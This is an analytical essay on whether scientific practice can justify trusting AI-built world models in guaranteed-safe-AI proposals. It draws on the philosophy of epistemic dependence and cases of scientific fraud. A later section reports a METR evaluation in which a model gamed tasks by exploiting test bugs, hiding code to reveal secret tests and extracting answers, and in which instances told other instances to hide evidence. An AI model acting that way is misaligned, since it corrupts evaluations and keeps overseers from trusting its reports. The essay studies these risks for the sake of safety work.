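# Scientific practice as a model for trusting theories no individual can verify

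## World models in provable AI safety and the appeal to science

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for certifying AI systems roughly as engineers certify bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants, with a quantitative argument that the chance of serious harm stays below a stated figure. The argument is a proof, or something close to one, about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The certificate can therefore be no more reliable than the model, and for many of the advocates' intended uses the model would be far too large for one person to check. One defence of relying on such a model compares it to science. Nobody has personally verified more than a small part of modern physics or medicine, yet people rely on both with good reason, because specialists know whom to trust, repeat one another's studies, test theories by their predictions and criticise one another's work in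 public. It is an open question how far this defence applies when AI systems build most of the theories and perhaps do most of the criticising.

The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, several of whom had arrived at similar schemes more or less separately. They object to current practice because it rests on testing. A developer trains a model, puts many questions to it and asks skilled people to attack it. This can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They contrast this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

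### The three components

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists balancing electricity grids among possible early demonstrations. Suppose an AI controller decides every four seconds which power stations and batteries should raise or lower their output, so that supply matches demand.

To certify a controller for a power grid, engineers first need a world model, which is a mathematical description they use to predict how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. This model would cover which lines join which substations, how fast a gas turbine responds to an order, how demand varies with the hour and the weather, and how often equipment fails.

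They also need a safety specification, which formally states which outcomes are acceptable in terms of the world model. It might require that no line carries more than its rated load, and that the probability of any hospital losing power in the next hour stays below one in a million. Nobody could write the second requirement without a world model, because a blackout happens on the network after the controller has sent its order. Without that model, a specification could only restrict what the controller outputs given what it receives, such as "never order a station above its maximum".

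The last component is the verifier, which checks whether a system or an action meets the safety specification according to the world model. It can examine the whole controller before deployment, or each order before it reaches a power station. Either way, the controller may be a neural network that nobody understands. Much of the approach's appeal is that people don't need to interpret the AI system as long as they can check what it proposes to do.

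Dalrymple and colleagues state this formally in an appendix. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). A verifier computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system consists of these four parts, with the verifier's result inside some permissible range.

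This definition does not include the actual world. The verifier works on ψ(π, m), which is a fact about the policy inside the model. People who live on the grid care about ψ(π, w), where w is the way the grid really behaves. Deriving ψ(π, w) from ψ(π, m) requires a further premise that ties m to w.

Suppose thousands of rooftop solar installations switch off together when the grid's frequency rises past a certain point, but the modellers left this out. The verifier correctly proves from their model that the controller's plan keeps the risk of a blackout under one in a million. On a bright afternoon, the frequency rises past that point, the panels switch off, and the grid loses supply that the plan depended on. Rechecking the proof any number of times would not have revealed the problem, because the premises never included the panels' behaviour.

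Advocates most want m to be a sound over-approximation of w, meaning that it may allow more than can really happen but never leaves out anything that can. This is why m returns a set of distributions rather than one. The modellers do not have to know what share of the panels will drop out, or even how likely each share is. They can let the model allow any share from none to all, and require the plan to be safe in every case. If, for every state s and action a, the distribution w(s, a) that governs the real grid after that action belongs to the set m(s, a) that the model allows, then the real grid is one of the cases the verifier has covered, and a bound that holds for all of those cases also holds for the real grid.

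That reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the premise that the sets leave nothing out. This premise is a claim about the grid, and no proof inside the model can establish it. Nor can modellers guard against omissions by making the sets as wide as they like. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, gave an extreme example in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with her and her co-author Ben Goldhaber on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She described a very simple model of toxicity that could class every molecule as uncertain and so forbid all synthesis. Such a model would be sound but useless. Likewise, a grid model in which any line may fail at any moment would certify no plan.

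### What an error rate does to a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the world model to be perfect, but they want the guarantee to account for its unreliability. A footnote works out a very simple case. Let the specification cover n steps, and let e be an upper limit on the probability that the model is wrong at any one step. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies and the system meets its specification. The probability of this is at least (1 − e)^n, so someone who accepts e should believe that the real system will meet its specification with at least that probability.

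(The multiplication works if e limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If e only limits each step taken by itself, the safe figure is 1 − ne, which is lower.)

With e = 0.001 and n = 1000, the bound is about 0.37, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports a guarantee below 50%. With e = 0.000001 and the same n, the bound is about 0.999. But the grid controller makes one decision every four seconds, or about 7.9 million a year, and over a year even e = 0.000001 gives a bound of roughly 0.0004. To keep the yearly bound at 0.99, e has to be near one in a billion.

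These are lower bounds, and the real prospects would be better because most errors in a grid model do not cause blackouts. Operators can also shorten the horizon by certifying a system for a limited period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. When the period ends, the system has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This keeps n small for each certificate and gives the modellers a chance to repair the model before the next one, though the risks of successive certificates still accumulate.

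None of this gives the value of e. The footnote starts from a case where "we have reason to believe" that the error rate is below some figure, and the reasons have to come from outside the mathematics. Watching the grid would not be enough. If N steps pass without an error, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/N, so supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion error-free steps, or about 380 years of operation on a grid that never changed. The rest of the justification has to come from knowing why the grid behaves as it does, and for that the modellers depend on physics, engineering and economics that they have mostly taken from other people.

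### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Two of the levels include probabilistic causal models, which describe which quantities influence which others and with what probabilities, so they can be used to work out the effects of an intervention. The illustrative grid examples in the table do not come from the paper.

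| Level | World model | What it might be for the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the code. | A controller trained on old operating records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state and has no readable parts |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by the credence it gives to specific human-made models | Many candidate theories of the grid with a probability on each, compared with published ones |
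| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, which human domain experts audit in full | A readable model whose every part some engineer has examined |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Line and transformer models with proofs that connect them to electromagnetism |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. | "The software never sends an order without a valid signature" |

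The upper levels are the most rigorous but apply to the fewest questions. Level 5 suits properties of a system's own outputs, which excludes a property like "no hospital loses power". At Level 4, the paper concedes that even a perfect model of physics would not settle many questions about safety, because the answers also depend on initial conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Nor can anyone deduce from it how many people will put the kettle on at half-time. The paper allows a single system to mix levels, perhaps with Level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for the people around it. Anything that involves people or living things therefore depends mostly on Levels 2 and 3, both of which rely partly on human science.

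A proposal by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and a co-author of the paper, fits naturally at Level 2. Ammann described it in The Cognitive Revolution as "cautious scientist AI". Ordinary machine learning tends to settle on one account of the data and can then be confidently wrong in a new situation. Bengio would instead have the machine infer a probability distribution over theories, P(T | D), which gives the probability of each theory T given the data D. This probability depends on how plausible T was beforehand and how well it predicts D. If several theories fit the grid's records equally well but disagree about what a certain order would do, the distribution preserves that disagreement as uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. The distribution can't be computed exactly for realistic problems, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to approximate it.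 One uses large neural networks that learn to draw theories in proportion to their probability, and more computation brings the draws closer to the true distribution. One could also favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back, so that people could read them.

In the Level 2 test, engineers would collect published models of, say, how transformers age or how demand responds to a cold snap, and look up the probability that the learned system gives to each. If a well-supported model gets almost no weight, something went wrong in the learning. The test takes little work because nobody has to read the system's own theories, but that also limits what it can show. It can expose a gap where human scientists already have an answer, but it can't assess the theories that hold the rest of the probability. A system might pass by putting 30% on the published transformer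 model and spreading the other 70% over theories of its own, some brilliant and some absurd. If the system trained on the same papers, a high credence may only show that it memorised them. Where the literature is wrong, the test penalises a system for being right. The paper also gives no figure for "sufficient credence".

Level 3 closes most of these gaps by having experts audit everything. In this report, an audit is an examination of a model, specification or result by someone who did not produce it. The difficulty is finding people who could audit everything.

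### What ARIA's thesis required

Version 1.1 of the ARIA thesis, the predecessor of version 2.0 (May 2026), aimed at Levels 2 to 4. In it, Dalrymple argued that teams of humans must audit mathematical models if the models are to count as ground truth about what might happen around an AI system, and so serve as the "root of trust" for its certificate. The modelling language must therefore be readable by people as well as suitable for formal proof. He expected AI "copilots" of human or near-human ability to draft the models under the supervision of domain experts. The programme would build tools for auditing and editing the models, managing versions, and holding threaded discussions of model components, somewhat like code review. He allowed that AI systems might hold some of these discussions with each other.

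Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people who trust the checker can trust the proof without reading it. But they can't justify trust in a world model by checking one small part, because any component may contain a false assumption.

Teams therefore have to divide the work. In The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described the hope that, if a model is made of separable parts, different experts could each take one component and confirm that it agrees with the best current understanding and treats its uncertainties properly. Nobody would audit the whole model. The links between components also need auditing, but by default they are nobody's speciality. One of Dalrymple's examples of models that have to work together is a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. An epidemiologist can approve the epidemic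 component and a power engineer the grid component, and the link between them can still contain an error.

The thesis also restricted early applications to problems "known in principle". Their main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", not that the phenomenon is hard to measure or that substantial aspects of the problem lack a solid scientific consensus. They also had to be predictable in principle, so that small uncertainties about the starting point would not swamp the forecast. The grid meets these conditions fairly well, because engineers agree on how networks carry current and the difficulty lies in the number of components.

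The auditors check the world model against scientific knowledge, and they divide up the checking the way scientists do.

### The argument from science

Neither the position paper nor the thesis nor the interview sets out the appeal to science as a complete argument, so the version here is a reconstruction. It draws on the paper's Levels 2 and 3, the thesis's requirements for team audit and prior consensus, Ammann's account of experts who each check a component, and a remark by Goldhaber in The Cognitive Revolution. He said that a world model of biology written from his own knowledge would be rudimentary and support only very weak guarantees, and that the aim is to draw on the whole body of human knowledge and the experts in every field.

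1. No scientist can verify all of modern science, or even all of the science that their own work depends on.
2. Scientists and the public rely on it all the same, and it is rational for them to do so.
3. What warrants this reliance is a set of social mechanisms (trust among specialists, replication, prediction, institutional criticism) and not any individual's understanding of the whole.
4. Those mechanisms can be applied to world models that AI systems build.

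One might draw the strong conclusion that people can trust such a world model as the basis for a safety certificate once it has come through the mechanisms, even though no individual understands it. The weaker conclusion is that the lack of individual understanding is not by itself an objection.

The weak conclusion needs only the first three premises. If it is rational to rely on science even though nobody understands all of it, then the rule "never rely on what no individual understands" is false, and critics cannot use it against AI-built models. Refuting this tempting rule is useful, but critics can still argue that these particular models have not been checked enough, or that all the checkers would miss the same thing.

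The strong conclusion needs a stronger version of premise 4 than the one stated. Anyone can convene a panel and hand it a model, but the mechanism has to work about as well on the new material as it did on the old, and well enough to support the number on the certificate. Scientists who accept a result do not normally claim that it will fail less than once in a billion uses. Engineers reach small failure rates by adding safety margins to accepted theory, which is a simple form of over-approximation. Bridges are the best evidence that this can succeed, and most people who design them have not verified the mechanics they use. However, the profession was able to learn from the collapses of the 1870s, and there would be no similar chance to learn from an AI system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

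Premise 3 is also ambiguous. It could mean that individual understanding does not matter as long as the mechanisms run, or that the mechanisms distribute understanding, so that nobody grasps the whole but somebody grasps each part. The second reading fits ordinary science better. It also fits Ammann's picture, in which every component has an expert who can say why it is right, but it does not fit a Level 2 model whose theories nobody has read. The analogy with science therefore supports the case for Level 3 much more strongly than the case for Level 2, but Level 3 is the one that requires large amounts of expert time.

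A grid model inside a verifier also differs from one in a journal because an AI system searches for plans that score well under it. The grid does not look for errors in the engineers' theory, but this search comes close to doing so, even if the system has no malice. Among millions of candidate plans that pass the verifier, the ones that score best may do so because the model is wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same worry about safety specifications, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation, and the same seems likely to be true of a world model.

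Little is settled about who would run the mechanisms. Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview for The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that a world model for a very general AI system would require a large-scale scientific process and asked whether any mechanism for it exists. Ammann replied that the scientific coordination remained to be seen to some extent. She cited the International Space Station as a precedent, since nations on poor terms had shared what they needed for safety and compatible equipment. Labenz also asked whether the separate world model might share the failures of the AI system it is meant to check. Goldhaber expected some correlation because both would draw on the same body of human knowledge, but he hoped it would help that people could audit one of them.

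### Assumptions that could be wrong, and domains that matter

A more basic objection is that the world may simply be too complicated for a world model good enough to rest a guarantee on. Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee and not a false one. This is right as far as known uncertainty goes, and it does not help with the solar panels that nobody thought of. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That shows at most that such a model could exist inside a machine; whether people could read one is a separate matter. (Advocates and critics also disagree about whether the world model has to predict as well as the AI system it polices, or only well enough on the variables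 that the safety specification mentions.)

Their remaining answer, which Ammann stressed in her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A developer who relies on testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. A world model only makes such assumptions explicit, which, Ammann said, lets others point out what the model fails to capture.

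This seems correct, and it refutes the idea that guaranteed safe AI is uniquely exposed to error about the world. But it gives no reason to think that the assumptions in any given model are true. Making assumptions explicit also helps only if somebody reads them. A machine-written model might state an assumption explicitly on line forty million, but critics will find it in practice only if the model is divided into parts that a specialist can understand and enough specialists want to look.

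Other critics, some of whom use formal methods themselves, argue that the domains where the approach is feasible are not the ones where it matters. Advocates, they say, cite closed, well-understood systems to show that it is feasible, but cite AI systems that could manipulate people or escape human control to show that it is important.

The advocates' own statements support part of this. Ammann said in The Cognitive Revolution that the framework does not suit a natural-language chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and propose that the model instead allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. This works for the grid, because demand has a ceiling, but is much less promising for a conversation with a persuasive machine. A set wide enough to be sound would include the person doing whatever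 the machine tried to persuade them to do, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every conversation. The paper's list of possible applications also goes well beyond what is "known in principle", including a medical diagnosis agent that needs a model of the human body and a climate agent that designs geoengineering schemes.

Goldhaber answers that the approach can spread gradually, like a spot of oil. Engineers would start with infrastructure and software, where models are tractable and verified systems would leave a hostile person or a rogue AI system less to attack. They would then extend the models as AI tools make them easier to build. Ammann added that the scheme is meant to be used alongside testing and other methods. This is a persuasive case for doing the work, since a grid controller with an accurate certificate would be valuable whatever happens elsewhere. But it gives up,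 at least for now, on a guarantee for the systems that caused the alarm. Each extension would also need a settled science for auditors to check against, and the study of how people respond to persuasive machines would have trouble meeting the thesis's standard of consensus.

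## How scientists rely on work they cannot check

An engineer who audits the transformer component of a grid model has probably never measured how fast transformer insulation decays. She read the figure in a technical standard. The standard's writers took it from laboratory papers, and the researchers who did those experiments used instruments that other people built. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, meaning that her belief rests on good grounds that other people have and she does not. An argument that uses science as a model for trust has to start with this dependence, because replication, prediction and criticism also depend on reports that somebody has to believe.

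### Knowing through other people

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) started the current debate. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition p and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B knows that A carried out the inquiry that p requires. Hardwig argues that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B could not have done the inquiry and cannot judge or understand A's evidence. He points out that denying this means accepting that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become.

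B's reasons are of an odd kind, because they concern A and not p. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p at all. The case for p gets no stronger when B hears about it, and a chain of people who defer to one another is worth nothing unless it ends with someone who has the evidence. (Many people would count an expert's word as evidence, since it makes p more probable. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that the question is delicate, and says most of his argument needs only the point that B's reasons depend on A's.)

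Scientists are in B's position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the participants, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. They then split into five regional groups to examine more than two million photographs and measure 300,000 interesting events, among which they found 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory the experiment was meant to inform, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

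Hardwig then uses letters to set out the structure of such a case, which the grid can illustrate. A chemist knows how insulation ages. A transformer engineer uses the chemist's findings to work out how often transformers fail. A forecaster knows how demand will grow. A modeller uses the engineer's failure rate and the forecaster's demand to derive the risk of a blackout, and a regulator accepts the modeller's figure. Does anyone know what the risk is?

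If the regulator or the modeller knows it, then a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. If knowledge requires possessing the evidence, then only the five of them together know it. Hardwig leaves his readers to choose between these views, though he suspects that most will find it easier to accept that the group knows. The only other option is to say that cooperative research never produces knowledge.

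A sequel, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), argues that the best evidence in a field usually exists only as the pooled reports of many people, so a scientist who trusted nobody would have less evidence, and worse. A scientist who relies on a colleague's report needs to know that the colleague is competent, but also that she has the character to be truthful, careful, and honest with herself about how much she knows. Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

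### Three thousand authors

Author lists have since grown about thirtyfold. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced a new particle that proved to be the Higgs boson, and the discovery papers listed around 3,000 names each. The teams, ATLAS and CMS, run separate detectors at different points on the Large Hadron Collider, which collides beams of protons. A Higgs boson decays too quickly for a detector to register it directly, so physicists infer it from a small excess of collisions whose debris, such as a pair of photons, adds up to one particular mass. ATLAS found its excess near 126 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses) and CMS near 125. Each excess was about five standard deviations above the expected background. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million attempts.

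Within each team, some groups calibrated the detector, others simulated the background, and others each analysed one type of decay. To guard against wishful thinking, the CMS analysts fixed their rules for selecting collisions before they looked at the data where a signal might appear. Internal reviewers questioned each analysis before the draft went to the whole collaboration.

The figure of one in 3.5 million accounts only for chance, and a faulty instrument can produce an excess of any size. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six standard deviations. They later traced the result mainly to a badly connected optical fibre. Having two detectors gives some protection against such faults. ATLAS and CMS have different magnets and measure photons with different materials, and separate teams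 analysed the data, so a bad cable in one would not produce a matching excess in the other. But both used protons from the same accelerator, much of the same theory and some of the same simulation software.

A single author could vouch for very little of the Higgs discovery. Someone who had spent the year aligning muon chambers could confirm that they were aligned. Many people on the author lists had not worked on the Higgs search, because the collaborations list everyone who has earned authorship through a share of the common work. Yet each part of the argument had several people who could explain why it was right, and the others knew who they were. The discovery is therefore not a precedent for trusting a theory that nobody understands even in part.

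### Processes nobody can follow

Computers put that arrangement under strain. Epistemic opacity is the condition of a process whose relevant steps a person cannot follow or check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if, given their nature, they could never know all the steps that matter, and he argued in 2009 that the simulations scientists used had already become opaque to people in this sense. (The definition is relative to the knower, so a computation that no human could follow might not be opaque to another machine. Paul Grünke and Boge have since added the category "fundamentally opaque" for processes that no one can know in full.)

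The obvious reply is that nobody needs to follow every step of a simulation. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that a simulation's equations and the method for solving them are still open to inspection. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees and adds that people could in principle do the calculation by hand. If the equations are justified, the computer represents them correctly and the numerical method rests on sound mathematics, it seems acceptable that no human could check the billion additions involved. This answer works for a simulation of a double pendulum, which a few lines of mechanics are enough to justify.

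It works less well for a climate model. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that scientists cannot check such a model part by part. On paper the model consists of modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and so on. In practice the modules exchange results throughout a run, and modellers adjust them so that the whole behaves sensibly. Suppose the cloud module reflects too much sunlight and someone compensates in another module. The model now gives the right global temperature. If a colleague later replaces the cloud module with a more accurate one, the results may get worse. So good results for the whole do not show that any part is right, and when the results are bad, nobody can easily say which part is to blame. (Climate groups have also borrowed one another's code, so agreement between their models is weaker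 evidence than it looks.)

This is a serious problem for the plan to have each expert sign off on one component of a world model. An expert can confirm that the cloud module matches the best current science and still learn little about what it will do inside the model. Advocates can answer that climate models got this way through decades of patching, and that a new model written in a strict formal language need not end up the same way. That seems fair for a power grid, where engineers can measure a transformer on its own and expect it to behave much the same once connected. It is less convincing for domains like climate or the human body, where the parts strongly affect one another and scientists can rarely test one alone.

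### What keeps colleagues honest

People who cannot check a result can partly assess the scientist who produced it. Scientists train for years under someone who sees their raw work. They also build a track record, and outsiders can ask other specialists what they think of it. Hardwig notes that asking only lengthens the chain, because the outsider now relies on the specialist's opinion of the scientist. Fabrication can end a career. Someone is also accountable for each piece of work, and Koskinen describes how this includes documenting it so that other experts could check it if they needed to. She adds that each of these controls also requires trust in the person who keeps the records or reviews the paper.

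Hardwig thought that bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between experts and the public, because peers "will be found out". The case of Jan Hendrik Schön shows how long that can take. Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of remarkable results from 1998 on, including transistors made from single molecules. By 2001 he was averaging a paper every eight days. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the results, but many attributed this to Schön's better samples or greater skill. Then physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise. In 2002 a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data files, saying that his computer lacked the space. The committee cleared his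 co-authors of misconduct. They had trusted a colleague with good training and a brilliant record, as the standard account says scientists must.

*Science Without Trust* (Machery, 2025) quotes a senior scientist who found that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had been inventing data. She wrote that she had stopped looking at his original data once his first exciting results came in. His good track record was supposed to justify her trust, but it also made the fraud easier because it led her to check less.

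Career penalties did not deter Schön, who worked alone, but they do deter many others. Paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or places on author lists, are a different problem because they exploit those penalties and the rewards that go with them. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, compared with about every fifteen years for the scientific literature as a whole. Fraud had also reached some of the editors who were supposed to keep it out. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, the researchers found a small group of editors who had handled 1.3% of the articles but 30% of those later retracted.

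It is still reasonable to rely on science. Fabricated papers are mostly ones that few people build on, and Schön's results drew the scrutiny that exposed him because they would have been so important if true. But the social controls take years to work, and they work best where many people have a stake in the answer.

### A colleague or an instrument

Koskinen argues that the usual account of scientific trust fails if an AI system does the theorising. Philosophers who hold that science needs trust mean something stronger than expecting a thing to work. Trust in their sense can be betrayed, so its object has to be an agent who can answer for what it does. A climber whose rope snaps hasn't been betrayed by the rope. Scientists do depend on instruments they don't understand, but this has been harmless because someone else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Relying on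 the instrument means trusting that person, just as crossing a bridge means trusting its engineers.

She argues that no one fills the engineer's role for an AI application built by machine learning. Even its developers cannot follow how it reaches its results, and no one can take informed responsibility for the value judgements in its output, such as how many false alarms to accept for each missed case. Scientists therefore depend on something they cannot trust, and they cannot trust anyone else to understand it for them. One of her examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch was in the picture, the classifiers reported a toaster almost regardless of what else was there, and it was not entirely clear why the trick worked.

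Koskinen doubts that a scientist and an AI application could together form one extended agent for which the scientist takes responsibility, because a person cannot take responsibility for a process they cannot monitor. A scientist would notice if the application identified a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

Several philosophers think she asks for too much. In *Living with Uncertainty*, the latest reply in his exchange with her, Uwe Peters (2024) argues that full transparency is an unusually demanding condition, since human science also reaches its conclusions by induction and can never rule out error. That is true, but it shows only that there is uncertainty, and a safety case has to state how much. Another reply, *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a structure,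 but scientists rely on it. *Of opaque oracles* argues that they are justified because researchers whom they have reason to trust have tested how reliable it is for a given use. On this view, scientists still have to trust other people, but those people are the ones who tested the system.

Machery disputes Koskinen's starting premise and argues that even human scientists do not have to trust one another. Trusting a colleague means acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager, for example, cannot trust even the best hitters to hit the ball, because they miss more often than they hit, but he relies on them when he puts them in the line-up. The distinction is useful because it shows that science could survive a collapse of trust. However, Machery states that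 someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. That is enough to justify trying an experiment, but not a figure on a safety certificate. Reliance in his sense also requires signs that the other party is trying to get things right.

Duede has no doubt that scientists can be justified in using deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind systems like AlphaFold2, and asks what sort of justification they have.

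The justification for relying on a trained neural network differs from the justification for relying on an instrument, a simulation or an expert. In a Geiger counter, a physical process connects the radiation to the reading. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding refraction because light would bend the same way whatever they believed about it. A trained network is a mathematical function, and no law of nature makes its outputs correspond to the world. Nobody can state the principles it applies, as scientists can for a simulation. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them.

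That leaves the network's past success, which Duede thinks is insufficient on its own. Training often yields many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Many real quantities also have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to cover. This weakens AlphaFold2 as a model for safety cases. Protein researchers can tolerate an occasional bad structure, especially if they test the important ones, but a safety case for the grid mostly concerns rare events that a test set is likely to miss. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the networks themselves, though he admits that the methods for this are immature. Žliobaitė (2025) still treats such systems as measuring instruments, ones that have learned how to measure, but agrees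 that this upsets standard ideas about uncertainty and responsibility.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts the opacity and still counts AlphaFold's untested predictions as knowledge, arguing that scientific knowledge belongs to a community and need not be transparent to its members. This goes further than Hardwig did. He allowed that a group might know what no member knows, but he meant a group whose members held the evidence between them.

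Koskinen concedes in a note, agreeing with Duede, that opacity does no harm if scientists use an AI system only to come up with hypotheses and then justify them separately. Chemists don't need to know how Kekulé's mind produced the ring structure of benzene, because they can judge the structure on public grounds. A readable world model could work in the same way. If an AI system writes the grid model and engineers can check each assumption against published measurements, the system's inner workings and character don't matter. Koskinen's argument still applies in full to a trained simulator that nobody can read. It also applies to a readable model if the evidence for it consists of measurements, searches and calculations that AI systems made and that people know only from the systems' reports. If an AI theorist did most of the science, people would be back in the position of Schön's co-authors.

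### When the theorist games the test

Whether an AI system reports its work honestly has become a practical question. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task had ruled out. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

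| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, because a model's competence and honesty can no longer be measured separately. Hardwig lists the two as separate things to know about a colleague, but a model that fails a task might have lacked the ability, or might have had it and taken a shortcut.

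These were programming tasks, and a model that exploits a test harness may not invent laboratory data. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. But an AI theorist's work would be tested too. If engineers judge a grid model by how well it predicts records they have held back, an AI modeller that finds those records can build a model that predicts them perfectly without representing how the grid works. This casts doubt on whether an AI theorist would meet Machery's minimum condition, that the other party is trying to give good reasons.

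METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence. METR still took some comfort, because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It worried about later models that show much less misbehaviour, since they might have become honest or might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record fits either explanation, as Schön's did for several years.

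The usual human safeguards look weak here. A model's track record covers only one version, and developers replace versions within months. The model also has no career to lose. Its developer can retrain it when it cheats, but penalising only detected cheating may teach it to hide cheating better. Courts and customers can still hold the developer to account, as they can the manufacturer of an instrument. That gives the company a reason to test carefully, but it doesn't provide what Koskinen was looking for, a person who understands how the system reached its result.

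Readers of METR's findings rely on METR, which in turn relied on OpenAI for some of its evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a log can do

In other respects an AI theorist is much easier to check than a person. Its operators can record every input, command and output. They can also save its starting state and run it again, changing one thing to see what difference it makes, which no laboratory can do with a human researcher. Schön claimed that he had deleted his data, so the committee had to reconstruct what he had done from his published graphs. With a complete log, a colleague could have looked for the measurements on the first day and found none.

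Evaluators can also use reruns to measure honesty, which in people is mostly judged by reputation. They can give the same system the same task a thousand times, leave the answer key within reach in half of the runs, and count how often it looks and how often it admits to looking. The results apply to every copy of that version, whereas testing one scientist's honesty reveals little about another's. METR could discuss the cheating in such detail because it had this kind of access, including to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem.

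Checking an AI system's work has technical limits. An exact rerun needs the same software and controlled randomness, and even then large models can give slightly different results, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. If the system ran a real experiment or searched the live internet, nobody can recreate the original conditions. The chain of thought may also leave out what produced an answer. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, because such training would push the model to hide its intentions there. A system that recognises an honesty test may also behave well only during the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

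The larger limit is that someone has to read the logs. A system that builds a world model with millions of components would produce far more text than its auditors could read, so other AI systems would do most of the reading. They might be very good at it. But if the reader is another instance of the same model, there is reason for caution, because there have been incidents in which one instance told another to hide the evidence.

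## Replication and the independence of checks

An operator who doubts one AI checker can add ten more, much as scientists repeat one another's work. A result that several teams have obtained deserves more confidence than a result from one, but how much more depends on whether the teams would have made the same mistakes. That is hard to know from outside, and it is easy to overestimate how independent the teams are.

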